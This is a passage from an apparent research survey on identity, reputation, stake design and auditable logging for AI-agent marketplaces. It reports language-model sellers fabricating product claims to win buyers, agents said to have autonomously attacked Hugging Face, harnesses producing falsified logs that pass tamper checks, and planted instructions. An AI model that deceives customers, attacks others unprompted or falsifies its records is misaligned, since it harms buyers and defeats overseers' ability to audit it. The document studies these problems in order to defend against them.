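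A verified legal owner gives the injured party someone to sue. It doesn't prove that the agent is honest or competent, and the owner may not be the only one responsible. Chan and colleagues also mention managers who review an agent's work and insurers who take on part of the liability. Checking documents costs money, and the owner gives up some privacy. The registry that linked the agent to its owner can withdraw the link. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to have a legal owner before it can enter their market, even if another agent created it. After a breach, the market's operator could revoke the agent's credentials, freeze its stake and flag its past transactions for investigation.

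None of these identities helps against an agent that doesn't show one. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, and investigators eventually traced them to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) use the case to argue for agent IDs, because the source of a future attack might be harder to find. But a runaway agent has no reason to show its ID, so requiring IDs works only where banks, shops and cloud providers turn away agents without one.

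### Why agents are harder to identify than firms

A user can copy an agent and its history in seconds, whereas a founder who wants a second company has to register it and start with no trading history. Agents can also fork into separate versions or merge with others. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that can track this ancestry, whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

It isn't obvious what to count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, considers counting models, running copies or groups that pursue the same goal. Each choice has problems, because systems from different companies can work together seamlessly. Nobody can yet reliably read an agent's aims from a model's billions of numbers, so an investigator has to infer from behaviour where one agent ends and another begins.

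In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Part of the ID identifies the system and part identifies the instance. A session that the user saves and reopens keeps its ID, because its past incidents are still relevant to how it may behave. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets a new ID linked to their common ancestor. An agent built from several others gets a new ID linked to its parts. A copy of a system that receives further training gets a new system name linked to the original.

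Chan and colleagues illustrate the use of these links with a phone scam. A user's agent creates sub-agents through several AI providers, and each sub-agent makes fraudulent calls. The telephone company records the ID behind every call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. Users can also break the links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or by running their own program that combines two agents without either provider noticing.

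Even a complete record of which agents were copied from which doesn't settle whether a copy should inherit the original's reputation. If copies inherit a good record, an owner can build one reputation and exploit it through a hundred copies at once. But if they start with no record, an owner can escape a bad one by making a copy. Attaching the record to the owner avoids both problems, which is a good reason to verify owners wherever agents are easy to copy.

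Tying agents to lasting identities and accountable owners also helps against Sybil identities, which are many apparently separate participants that one party controls. Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and setting up fake accounts to stream it. Each account could have passed for an ordinary listener on its own.

### What free names cost everyone else

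In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how cooperation changes when people can freely take new names. In their model, players meet at random in each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while its victim loses 1. Some players leave after every round and new ones take their places. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name.

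When players have permanent names, a mild punishment is enough to keep everyone cooperating, as long as no more than half of the players leave each round. Players defect against a cheat for one round and then forgive it. This punishment fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. If the others cooperate with newcomers, the cheat can get 2 from a new victim every round, while honest players get at most 1.

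Established players can protect themselves by treating newcomers badly at first. A cheat still gains 1 by defecting, but under its new name it loses 1 to the next established player it meets, whereas under its old name it would have gained 1. Honest newcomers get the same treatment. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for parents of premature babies that discovered one of its members was an impostor. The group began checking that people really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

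In theory, the players could avoid treating newcomers badly by threatening that everyone will defect forever if anyone defects once. But a single malicious player or accidental defection would then end cooperation across the whole market. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small rate of malice or mistakes, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. The players in their model already see every name's full history, so better records would not remove the problem.

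Disposable identities may be a worse problem in agent markets than they were on the web forums of 2001. Software can register new names by itself, and where agents last for only one task, nearly every participant is a newcomer. Even a permanent name does little to deter misconduct by an agent that won't exist in the next round. Penalties in such markets have to reach the agent's owner, who will still be there.

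### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

The stakes in that game never change, but in a real market a good reputation brings bigger orders. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles more of other people's money as its reputation improves, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

Take a single period first. The agent can do the work and collect its fee, or it can steal what it can reach, lose its stake and start again. The model uses these quantities:

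| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Value of the business entrusted to the agent in the period | Varies |
| θ | Share of *v* that the agent can steal | 0.5 |
| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of *v* | 0.05 |
| κS | Stake lost by cheating, as a share of *v* | 0 at first |
| *a* | Income given up per period on each unit of stake | 0.02 |
| κR | Fixed cost of starting again after cheating | 20 |

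Stealing brings in (θ − κS)*v* − κR. Honest work brings in *fv* − *a*κS*v*, leaving aside the cost of providing the service. Subtracting the second from the first shows that cheating pays at once when

[θ − *f* − κS(1 − *a*)]*v* − κR > 0.

With no stake, the condition becomes 0.45*v* > 20, so cheating pays once the agent handles more than about 44. At *v* = 100 the immediate gain is 25, and a stake of about 26% of *v* removes it. At *v* = 1,000 the gain is 430 and the stake has to be about 44%, because the fixed cost of starting again is small relative to the volume. If starting again under a new name costs 1 instead of 20, cheating pays once the agent handles just over 2.

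The 26% is a minimum, since it leaves out what an honest agent spends on the work itself. If the work costs 10, the gain from cheating at *v* = 100 rises to 35 and the necessary stake to about 36%. The stake also has to grow when some thefts go unnoticed, as the fine does in the prisoner's dilemma. If the operator catches only half of them, the original 26% becomes at least 52%.

The full model also accounts for future income. It describes a reputation by its score and its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports the score, and both bring in business. In each period the agent compares cheating with staying honest. Cheating yields what it can steal now plus the value of carrying on with a damaged or new identity, while honesty yields its honest profit now plus the value of keeping its reputation. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 sets how much the next period's income counts today, and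 it is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that reputations change very slowly, there is no stake, and an agent that starts again earns almost nothing. Honest work is then worth *fv*/(1 − β), the value of collecting the fee for ever, and theft is worth θ*v* − κR. If β is 0.85, an agent entrusted with 100 can expect about 33 from honesty and 30 from theft, so it stays honest. If a better reputation gets it entrusted with 200, it can expect about 67 from honesty and 80 from theft, so it steals. If β is 0.95, honesty is worth more than theft whatever the amount entrusted. In general, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β) and shrinks when θ is smaller.

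Future income can also replace much of the stake. For the agent entrusted with 200, the one-period condition requires a stake of 36%, but in this simplified case about 8% is enough once future income is counted. An operator that used only the one-period condition could demand a far larger stake than it needs.

An operator that catches a thief should also close its account rather than just lower its score. Gatta and colleagues compare a thief that keeps its name with a lower score to one that has to start from nothing. A thief that keeps its name keeps its long record too, which still attracts some business, so cheating is generally more tempting when the account stays open.

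Stakes burden agents that never cheat. At *v* = 100, a 26% stake costs an honest agent about 0.5 per period, a tenth of its fee. If *a* is greater than 1 − β, an honest agent's payments over time add up to more than the stake itself, which a thief loses only once. Raising the stake can then make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business. In the slow-reputation case, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief as long as *a* is less than *f*. They also prove that, for agents that always stay honest, a larger stake never improves the quality of service and may lower it, because it makes the extra business that good work attracts less profitable.

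Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating. Operators could also pay interest on the stake or accept assets that have few other uses, though a thief may not much mind losing such an asset. They have not yet tested this theory on data from real agent markets. It predicts the direction of each rule's effect, but an operator would have to measure θ and the cost of starting again before deciding how large the stake should be.

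### Limiting what strangers can take

AgentValve instead limits how much an unknown agent can take, without identifying its owner. Zhang and colleagues designed it for markets that anyone can join, where researchers have already found widespread signs of fake ratings.

Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to particular other agents. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose honest agents have extended trust of 10 to each of two identities that belong to an attacker. At any one moment, they can lose at most 20 to the attacker in total. The attacker can create thousands more identities and have them vouch for one another, but every payment to them from an honest buyer must still cross one of those two links.

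While a payment is unresolved, the system reserves the trust that the payment relies on. A satisfied buyer releases that trust and extends the same amount directly to the seller, while a complaint destroys the reserved trust. New sellers get their first trust from founding agents the designers assume are honest, and pay a non-refundable fee equal to the amount. Someone who creates many fake (Sybil) identities therefore gets no free trust from them.

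In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the money at risk stayed at the limit, while under two rules based on ratings it grew in proportion to the number of identities. That result follows from the design, so the figures on expense and failed payments are more informative. Approving a simple payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. On a network of 1,055 participants that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, only half of the payments went through even under the loosest settings they tested. For 44% of payments, no set of routes had enough trust. On a denser simulated network of 8,192 agents, nearly all payments went through under similar settings. The system would therefore work best in a market where many agents have already dealt with one another, and newcomers would still have to earn trust.

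The limit also applies only to a single moment. A seller gains trust from each satisfied buyer, so it can still build up a good record and then use it to defraud buyers, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system releases the trust and the seller can steal again. A hostile buyer can also keep reserving trust so that others can't use it, or destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. The damage from false complaints is only loosely limited. If payments may pass through ten links, the buyer can destroy up to nine times as much trust as it has paid to honest agents.

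### Privacy, exclusion and power

A lasting ID lets others collect a history of what an agent does. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that companies could track an agent's ID across services, much as they use cookies to track people across websites, and learn what its owner likes and buys. Attackers could use the same history to choose which agents to hijack. Linking IDs to legal names would add risks for whistleblowers and potential targets of harassment.

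Hadfield and colleagues reply with a design from a workshop of researchers, companies and regulators. Other parties see only an agent's pseudonym, while a registry records its owner. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process after the agent has caused harm. Checks depend on the risk, so a seller might ignore identity for a small purchase, while a bank might ask for proof of authority before a large transfer. The pseudonyms are "pairwise", which normally means an agent uses a different one with each counterparty. This prevents sellers from comparing notes about a customer, but it also prevents customers from comparing notes about a seller, unless the registry combines their records.

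An older idea from Friedman and Resnick avoids that problem. An issuer gives each person one free pseudonym per "arena", such as a marketplace, and guarantees that nobody can get a second or a replacement. Standard encryption keeps the pseudonym separate from the person's real name. People can then build reputations inside the marketplace that don't follow them elsewhere. With agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, because otherwise an owner could get more pseudonyms by making more agents.

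Exclusion is harder to avoid. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee for each new name lets everyone trust newcomers, but it also keeps out people who expect to gain little from the market. A stake in proportion to volume is less of a barrier than a flat fee. In the example above, agents that handle less than 44 need no stake. But this exemption is safe only while starting again costs about 20, and the operator can't make it expensive for cheats to start again without also making it expensive for newcomers to join.

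People who run agents on their own computers face another barrier, because they have no AI provider to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service that would issue them IDs, much as Let's Encrypt automatically gives websites free security certificates. They would also require IDs mainly for consequential actions, such as large payments or contacting people, and let agents without one use services more slowly. These measures would keep small participants connected, but free, automatic IDs wouldn't deter cheats, who could get a new identity just as easily.

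Whoever issues and revokes identities decides who can do business. An issuer might exclude people unfairly, or a government might force it to reveal people's identities. It might also do its job badly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than the sites it didn't. Chan and colleagues propose supervising such issuers and making them publish their procedures. An operator could also let one body verify owners and another rule on breaches, so that neither could exclude an agent alone. The proposals give much less detail on how an owner could appeal against a wrongful revocation. Both this gap and any failure of the registry itself would matter more as more of the market came to depend on one registry.

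Strict checks also make a verified identity worth borrowing or stealing. An owner in good standing might lend one to somebody who has none, or use it to buy things for them. Lenders risk their own reputations, which should discourage some of them. A victim of identity theft may be held responsible for spam or attacks by somebody else's agent, and may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore argue in their 2024 paper that investigators should never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Without that protection, a registry could reduce fraud against customers but shift part of the harm to people whose identities were stolen.

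## Designing a reputation system

An operator that can recognise an agent from one deal to the next still has to decide which events count towards its reputation, who may rate it, what proof of a transaction a rater needs, how to combine the ratings, and what happens to an agent with a low score. ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, leaves most of these choices open.

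The registry went live in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity and publishes ratings of it, and other services are supposed to judge which ratings to believe. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB and 15% on Base had a valid registration file listing at least one service. The researchers checked only that the file listed a service, so the share of agents that would answer a request may be even lower, although the abstract calls the services live.

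### Which events count

ERC-8004 accepts almost any number under any label. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of 36.5, because some raters scored out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries record revenue, typically around 1,600. A buyer's agent that averaged all the entries, whatever their label, would therefore rank a seller with high revenue above one with perfect reviews.

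The designers wanted this flexibility so one registry could hold uptime, response times and investment returns. A buyer can filter by label, but this doesn't help when raters use different scales under the same label. Xiong and colleagues recommend a list of approved labels, each specifying a unit, a permitted range and whether higher is better, plus one standard label for an overall rating.

Scores also stay on the blockchain where raters posted them. For 159 agents with ratings on both BNB and Base, the scores on one were essentially uncorrelated with the scores on the other. Combining the scores would give a fuller record but would also let a cheat fake ratings wherever that was cheapest and use them everywhere. Xiong and colleagues would make each blockchain's ratings reliable before combining them.

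### Who may rate, and with what proof

ERC-8004 bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get round this by rating the agent from a new wallet with a little money in it. Raters don't need to deposit a stake or to have dealt with the agent. They can attach proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of raters on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a standard for paying web services automatically.

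Xiong and colleagues looked for fake raters by tracing the funding of each rater's wallet. A new wallet needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so they looked up who had first funded each wallet, who had first funded that funder's wallet, and so on back to the start. Raters whose funding traced back to the same source were flagged as coordinated, which included 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged ratings, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings.

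On BNB, a suspect group of 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there, and 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the behavior of a second group, on Base, where one operator funded 80 wallets. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one then stopped rating.

A shared funder is weaker evidence when there is no such pattern. A currency exchange or an agent platform may fund many customers' wallets from one account, and the test could mistake those customers for conspirators. On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of ratings with proof of payment, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean nothing, since anyone can make one up. But in their appendix they trace 669 of the 770 proofs to real payments, all but one of which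 went into the escrow account of a single marketplace. Either coordinated raters were paying real money, or the test flagged genuine customers of that marketplace. The flagged shares are therefore best read as estimates of how many raters have linked funding, and the number of fraudulent raters could be lower.

Even a genuine payment doesn't prove that a rater is independent. An owner can pay their own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, minus a small fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers reputation from payments instead of reviews, but counts only payments connected to sellers that the buyer already uses.

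Suppose a buyer has spent $10 at a translation service. Another customer has spent $2 there and $50 with a new seller. In the simplest version of Anduin, this connection is worth $2 to the new seller's score, the smallest of the three amounts. A cheat can fake the $50 by paying itself. But to make the connection worth more, it has to spend real money at the translation service, and it doesn't get that money back.

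Ramji and colleagues tested the idea on 66 million x402 payments worth $6.1 million. Their best version ranked the buyer's eventual choice of seller first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of each seller's customers. Manipulating the ratings cost a simulated attacker about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a standard recommendation method. Since the median payment was one cent, 20% may still be very little money. The test also measured how well the system predicted buyers' choices, which is weak evidence of whether they got good service. A new seller with no connection to a buyer's existing suppliers gets no score, and an attacker that runs one of those suppliers can get around the protection.

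### How to combine the ratings

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and raters can post numbers as large as 10³⁸. One rating can therefore move any agent's score to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero.

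Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 stops this trick, but it doesn't make manipulation expensive. To raise the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t*, a cheat then needs *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) extra ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two extra ratings to reach 90. Among the agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, the median agent needed one. Posting it cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB and 0.3 cents on Base. For comparison, the median agent with traceable income on Base had received 70 cents.

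Xiong and colleagues recommend scoring agents by their median rating, or by an average that leaves out extreme ratings, and capping how much one rater can contribute to the score. One rater on the Base blockchain had rated the same agent 1,181 times. These measures protect agents that many people have rated, but rated agents had on average only two to seven ratings each, depending on the blockchain. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough to set the median, and on Base those five would cost less than two cents in total.

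Their other recommendations would do more for a typical agent, because they make each fake rating cost more. Each rating would have to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Influence would cost more when more money is at stake, for instance by requiring a deposit that raters lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. The cap on influence would apply jointly to all wallets with the same funder or verified identity, so opening more wallets wouldn't help. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these rules. A cap based on funding would also limit honest customers who got their money from the same exchange, unless they could verify their identities separately.

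The registry's designers didn't intend the plain average to be a trust score, and their specification warns against using it without choosing the raters. Choosing raters requires a record of which ones are reliable, but the services that were supposed to provide one have yet to appear. Filtering ratings also can't stop owners from selling their reputations. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings go with it, even to a buyer who hasn't earned them.

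### What a low score does

A score changes behaviour only if it has consequences. The operator can show scores to buyers, move low-rated sellers down the list or block them. It could also let buyers' agents pay any seller above a certain score, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the score then doesn't limit how much money buyers may lose.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty called CARP for marketplaces that see complaints but can't check whether a product is as described. In the simulated market, language-model sellers wrote listings for real products from 3,350 brands. The researchers hid some of each product's true features from the seller and counted an added claim as fabricated if the full product record didn't support it.

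Telling the sellers to be honest did not work well. When the prompt told them to list only genuine features but also added competitive pressure, they fabricated 63–80% of the claims they added. With other wordings, the rate ranged from 43% to 93%. The most effective wording was a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty, but it made a substantial difference for only two of the four models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Language-model buyers preferred a listing padded with false features at least 80% of the time.

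The prompts probably make honesty look harder than it is. One form of pressure was an instruction that the seller's only objective was to beat competitors. The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily read as covering the honesty instruction. The fabrication rates partly reflect which of two conflicting orders a model follows. All four models are also old by late 2026.

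CARP lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) · max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *r* is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, which the platform displays as up to five stars. *D* is the share of its buyers who complain, τ is the complaint rate the platform allows without penalty, *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher it becomes as reputation rises. Reputation also recovers by ρ(1 − *r*) each round.

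The platform forgives some complaints because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. It estimates the rate of these mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that most sellers are nearly honest, and sets τ somewhat higher than that rate. In the simulation, the rate was 5% and τ was about 0.075.

The penalty is harsher for well-rated sellers because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice or report a lie. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. They chose this figure rather than measuring it, and the platform can't estimate it from complaints because it has no record of which buyers were misled.

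In this example, two sellers both have four stars. One is honest, while the other misleads half of its buyers, a quarter of whom complain. The table uses Yang and colleagues' values for λ, τ and mistaken complaints, and sets *c* = 1 and ρ = 0.1 for illustration.

| Step | Honest seller | Dishonest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation before, *r* | 0.80 (4 stars) | 0.80 (4 stars) |
| Complaints from misled buyers | 0 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
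| Mistaken complaints | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Complaint rate, *D* | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Excess over τ | 0 | 0.075 |
| Severity, 1 + λ*r* | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Penalty, *P* | 0 | 0.29 |
| Recovery, ρ(1 − *r*) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reputation after | 0.82 (4.1 stars) | 0.53 (2.6 stars) |

A one-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose only 0.13. If the platform instead deducted *cD* and forgave nothing, the honest seller's reputation would keep falling until it reached 0.5, or two and a half stars, where recovery would balance the mistaken complaints.

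### How well CARP works

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other policies and with no penalty at all, in markets of 30 sellers over five rounds. They scored each policy by adding the share of buyers misled into choosing a product to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. CARP did best with all four models and came close to a hypothetical platform that knew the truth. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under each of three established methods of scoring sellers or detecting changes in complaints, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the forgiven complaints.

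In this comparison, a seller's agent received a short note, which Yang and colleagues call SPARC, after any round in which its score fell. The note said that whatever the agent had changed in its last listing was hurting it, and told it to reverse the change. A version with memory kept repeating the lesson after the score recovered, because some sellers went back to lying without the reminder.

In a separate experiment, some sellers faced the penalty but, instead of the note, got a neutral message at the same moments asking them to review how they organised their listings. They fabricated about as much as sellers who faced no penalty. With both the penalty and the note with memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Reputation also performed weakly in CoopEval, a benchmark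 of ways to get language models to cooperate. So CARP on its own can protect buyers by taking sales away from dishonest sellers, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that it will make these models honest.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, since the note never mentions honesty and, in this experiment, sellers cut their false claims only when lying reduced their sales. But the note also gives a direct order, and only sellers whose score had fallen received it. They report that when a version of the note appeared every round, even sellers who lost nothing by lying became honest, so some of the effect may be obedience. In a real market, the platform could send the note with the lower score, but it doesn't control the seller's prompt, so an owner who profits from lying could tell the agent to ignore the note.

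CARP also tolerates any lie that brings in few enough complaints. In the example above, the dishonest seller could mislead one buyer in eight and stay at the forgiven rate of 7.5%. If only a tenth of misled buyers complained, it could mislead half of them. At that point the harsher treatment of well-rated sellers makes no difference, because it multiplies an excess of zero. Yang and colleagues found that a perfectly calculating seller could do only modest harm under most of the conditions they tried, but that the penalty fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. That is quite likely for a claim such as "organic", one of their own examples, which a buyer can't check even after using the product. (The models themselves were bad at this game. When told to stay just under the limit, they overshot and lost their reputations, though they still misled 24–35% of buyers.)

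Small sellers face the opposite problem. If buyers complain by mistake 5% of the time on average, an honest seller with 20 buyers in a round will get two or more mistaken complaints, enough to exceed the limit, in about 26% of rounds. An honest seller with 1,000 buyers almost never exceeds it. An operator could avoid this by waiting until a seller has enough sales before applying the penalty, but then a cheat could sell a little, stop before the penalty applies, and start again.

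The simulation also leaves out hostile complaints, which experience with ERC-8004 suggests would be common wherever they were cheap to file. Suppose the honest four-star seller has 200 real orders and ten mistaken complaints. If a rival places 15 more orders and complains about every one, the complaint rate rises to 11.6% and the seller's rating falls to 3.3 stars. Trusted sellers are the best targets because CARP penalizes them more severely. An operator using CARP would therefore need to check that complaints came from separate, paying customers and limit how many could come from one owner.

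Five rounds are too few to show what sellers do once they understand the system. The simulated sellers also couldn't collude, move to another platform, or abandon a bad name for a new one. Changing names can be profitable in the markets that Gatta and colleagues model. Each of these actions would bring back some of the harm that CARP prevents, in another form.

### What buyers' agents do with a score

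In a simulation that Harvard Business Review described in September 2026, AI agents represented companies looking for business partners. Agents were more likely to engage with another company, propose an exploratory meeting and judge a deal viable when reputations were visible. Giving agents more authority helped mainly later, when they had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it. Disclosing more commercial information was the only change that helped consistently. A rigid interaction protocol reduced progress in the early and middle stages.

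Operators should be cautious about drawing conclusions from this article, because it gives no effect sizes and doesn't name the models. It also measures whether deals moved forward, so a protocol that stops bad deals would look like a failure. The article suggests that a reputation helps an agent decide whom to talk to, while the decision to sign depends more on other things. It recommends signals that agents can compare directly, such as delivery performance, verified results, disputes and repeat business.

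Buyers' agents can also concentrate too heavily on one seller. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which language-model agents chose carriers. Some agents saw each carrier's true reliability, others a rating that never changed, and others a live customer rating. In all three cases the agents settled on a single favourite on the first day, before live ratings could have contained much information. Of the four remedies tested, only showing how much capacity each carrier had left made a clear difference. The crowding resembles that in the server experiment, where agents with correct information all chose the same machine. Even an accurate score can therefore do harm if every buyer's agent responds to it in the same way. The carrier that starts with a slight lead then also gets most of the chances to build a record.

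### When a score becomes a target

A score is informative when its raters are separate customers, have spent money they can't get back, and can tell whether they got what they paid for. Most ERC-8004 ratings fail at least one of these conditions. Ratings based on payments to one's own agent fail the first two, and complaints about claims that buyers can't check fail the third.

Cheats have a reason to fake ratings once a fake costs less than the profit it brings in. At 0.27 cents per rating on Base, one extra sale with a profit of ten cents would pay for 37 fakes. The gain depends on how many buyers use the score, so a score that nobody bothers to manipulate during a trial may become worthless after buyers start to rely on it. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings seem to have gone mostly to agents that could gain business from them. They affected 81% of rated agents that listed a service, compared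 with 26% of rated agents overall. Among agents that listed a service and also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points. On Base, flagged ratings affected nearly all rated agents, including 98.5% of those that had no registration file and so advertised nothing to buy. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

An operator can test its own scores by buying from a random sample of sellers, as an ordinary customer would, and comparing what arrives with the ratings. If highly rated sellers deliver no better than the rest, the score has stopped being useful. The same purchases would show how often buyers complain when a product isn't as described, a rate that CARP needs and that can't be calculated from complaints alone.

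## Recording messages and actions so they can be audited

A test purchase can show that a highly rated seller delivers poor work, but to find out which of the agents behind the sale went wrong, an operator needs a record of what each agent sent and did. The record has to include every relevant event, show who produced each entry, and keep the entries in an order that nobody can change. It also has to link each agent to a responsible person or company. Somebody needs access to read the record and the authority to act on it.

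### Checking a simple claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first restates this as a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must match a permission that a person granted beforehand, naming the recipient and the file. The agent logs its actions, an authorisation server logs permissions, and the mail gateway logs deliveries, each in a separate record.

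For one email, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the server's log contains no permission. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. For a third email, the server's log for that hour was lost, so the auditor can't tell whether the firm broke its policy. Proving the claim is harder than disproving it, because the auditor must rule out emails that the agent never logged. In Zhao's last example, the agent's log passes every test for tampering but lists three emails, while the gateway recorded four from the same account.

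The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for the uses it lists and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### An order that nobody can rewrite

The usual protection against tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log roughly as follows:

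1. The logging program numbers the first entry, *e*₁, and computes a hash from a fixed starting value, the number and the entry: *h*₁ = H(*h*₀, 1, *e*₁).
2. It feeds each hash into the next one, so *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, 2, *e*₂) and *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, 3, *e*₃).
3. The operator gives the latest hash, *h*₃, to somebody outside its control. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the entries. If anyone has altered or removed *e*₂, the result no longer matches *h*₃.

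Without the outside copy, an operator could change *e*₂ and recompute everything after it. Signatures also prove which key produced an entry, so unless someone has stolen the key, an owner can't plausibly deny what the agent sent.

### Why a log needs a second writer

Neither protection shows that the log was true or complete when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. The harness, the program that runs such an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. The researchers made one harness leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. Its hash chain verified all 28 false logs. Logs can also lose events without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left tool calls out of the log in 19 of 28 ordinary runs.

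Reading a log carefully catches only some alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, their best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, and a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. Comparing the harness's log with a second log, which the test environment kept outside the harness, worked much better. On one set of runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

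Messages between different owners' agents are easier to audit in a marketplace, because the sender, the recipient and the marketplace operator can each log them. Comparing the logs can reveal gaps in any one of them, unless the parties collude. But the logs don't cover what an agent does outside the marketplace.

An auditor who reads the log can only report harm unless they can also demand missing records, freeze a payment or suspend an agent. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway check permissions before it delivers anything, which would stop an unapproved email instead of just recording it. Such checks can be fast. In tests, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that checking actions before they ran and logging them in tamper-evident form added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

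### Tracing a leak through three agents

Suppose a shop's agent, A, asks a logistics firm's agent, B, to send a courier one customer's address. B passes the job to a third company's mail agent, C, and the courier receives the addresses of all 500 customers. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that agents sign every message and name the earlier messages they are acting on. A log of that kind might look like this:

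| Entry | Written by | Event | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Agent A | Asks B to send the courier one address | – |
| 42 | Agent B | Gives C a file to email to the courier | 41 |
| 43 | Agent C | Emails the file | 42 |
| 44 | Mail gateway | Delivers a file with 500 addresses | 43 |

The auditor starts at entry 44 and works backwards. If entries 42 to 44 all contain the same hash of the file, the file was already wrong when B handed it over, and entry 41 shows that A had asked for only one address. Without the links between entries, C might look like the only agent at fault. Once the auditor has traced the error, the owner behind each responsible agent's registered identity can be held responsible.

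We can't tell from the log alone why B chose that file. B may have misread the request, its owner may have wanted the courier to have the whole list, or an attacker may have planted an instruction in something B read. Similarly, a record that a person approved an email doesn't show what they understood.

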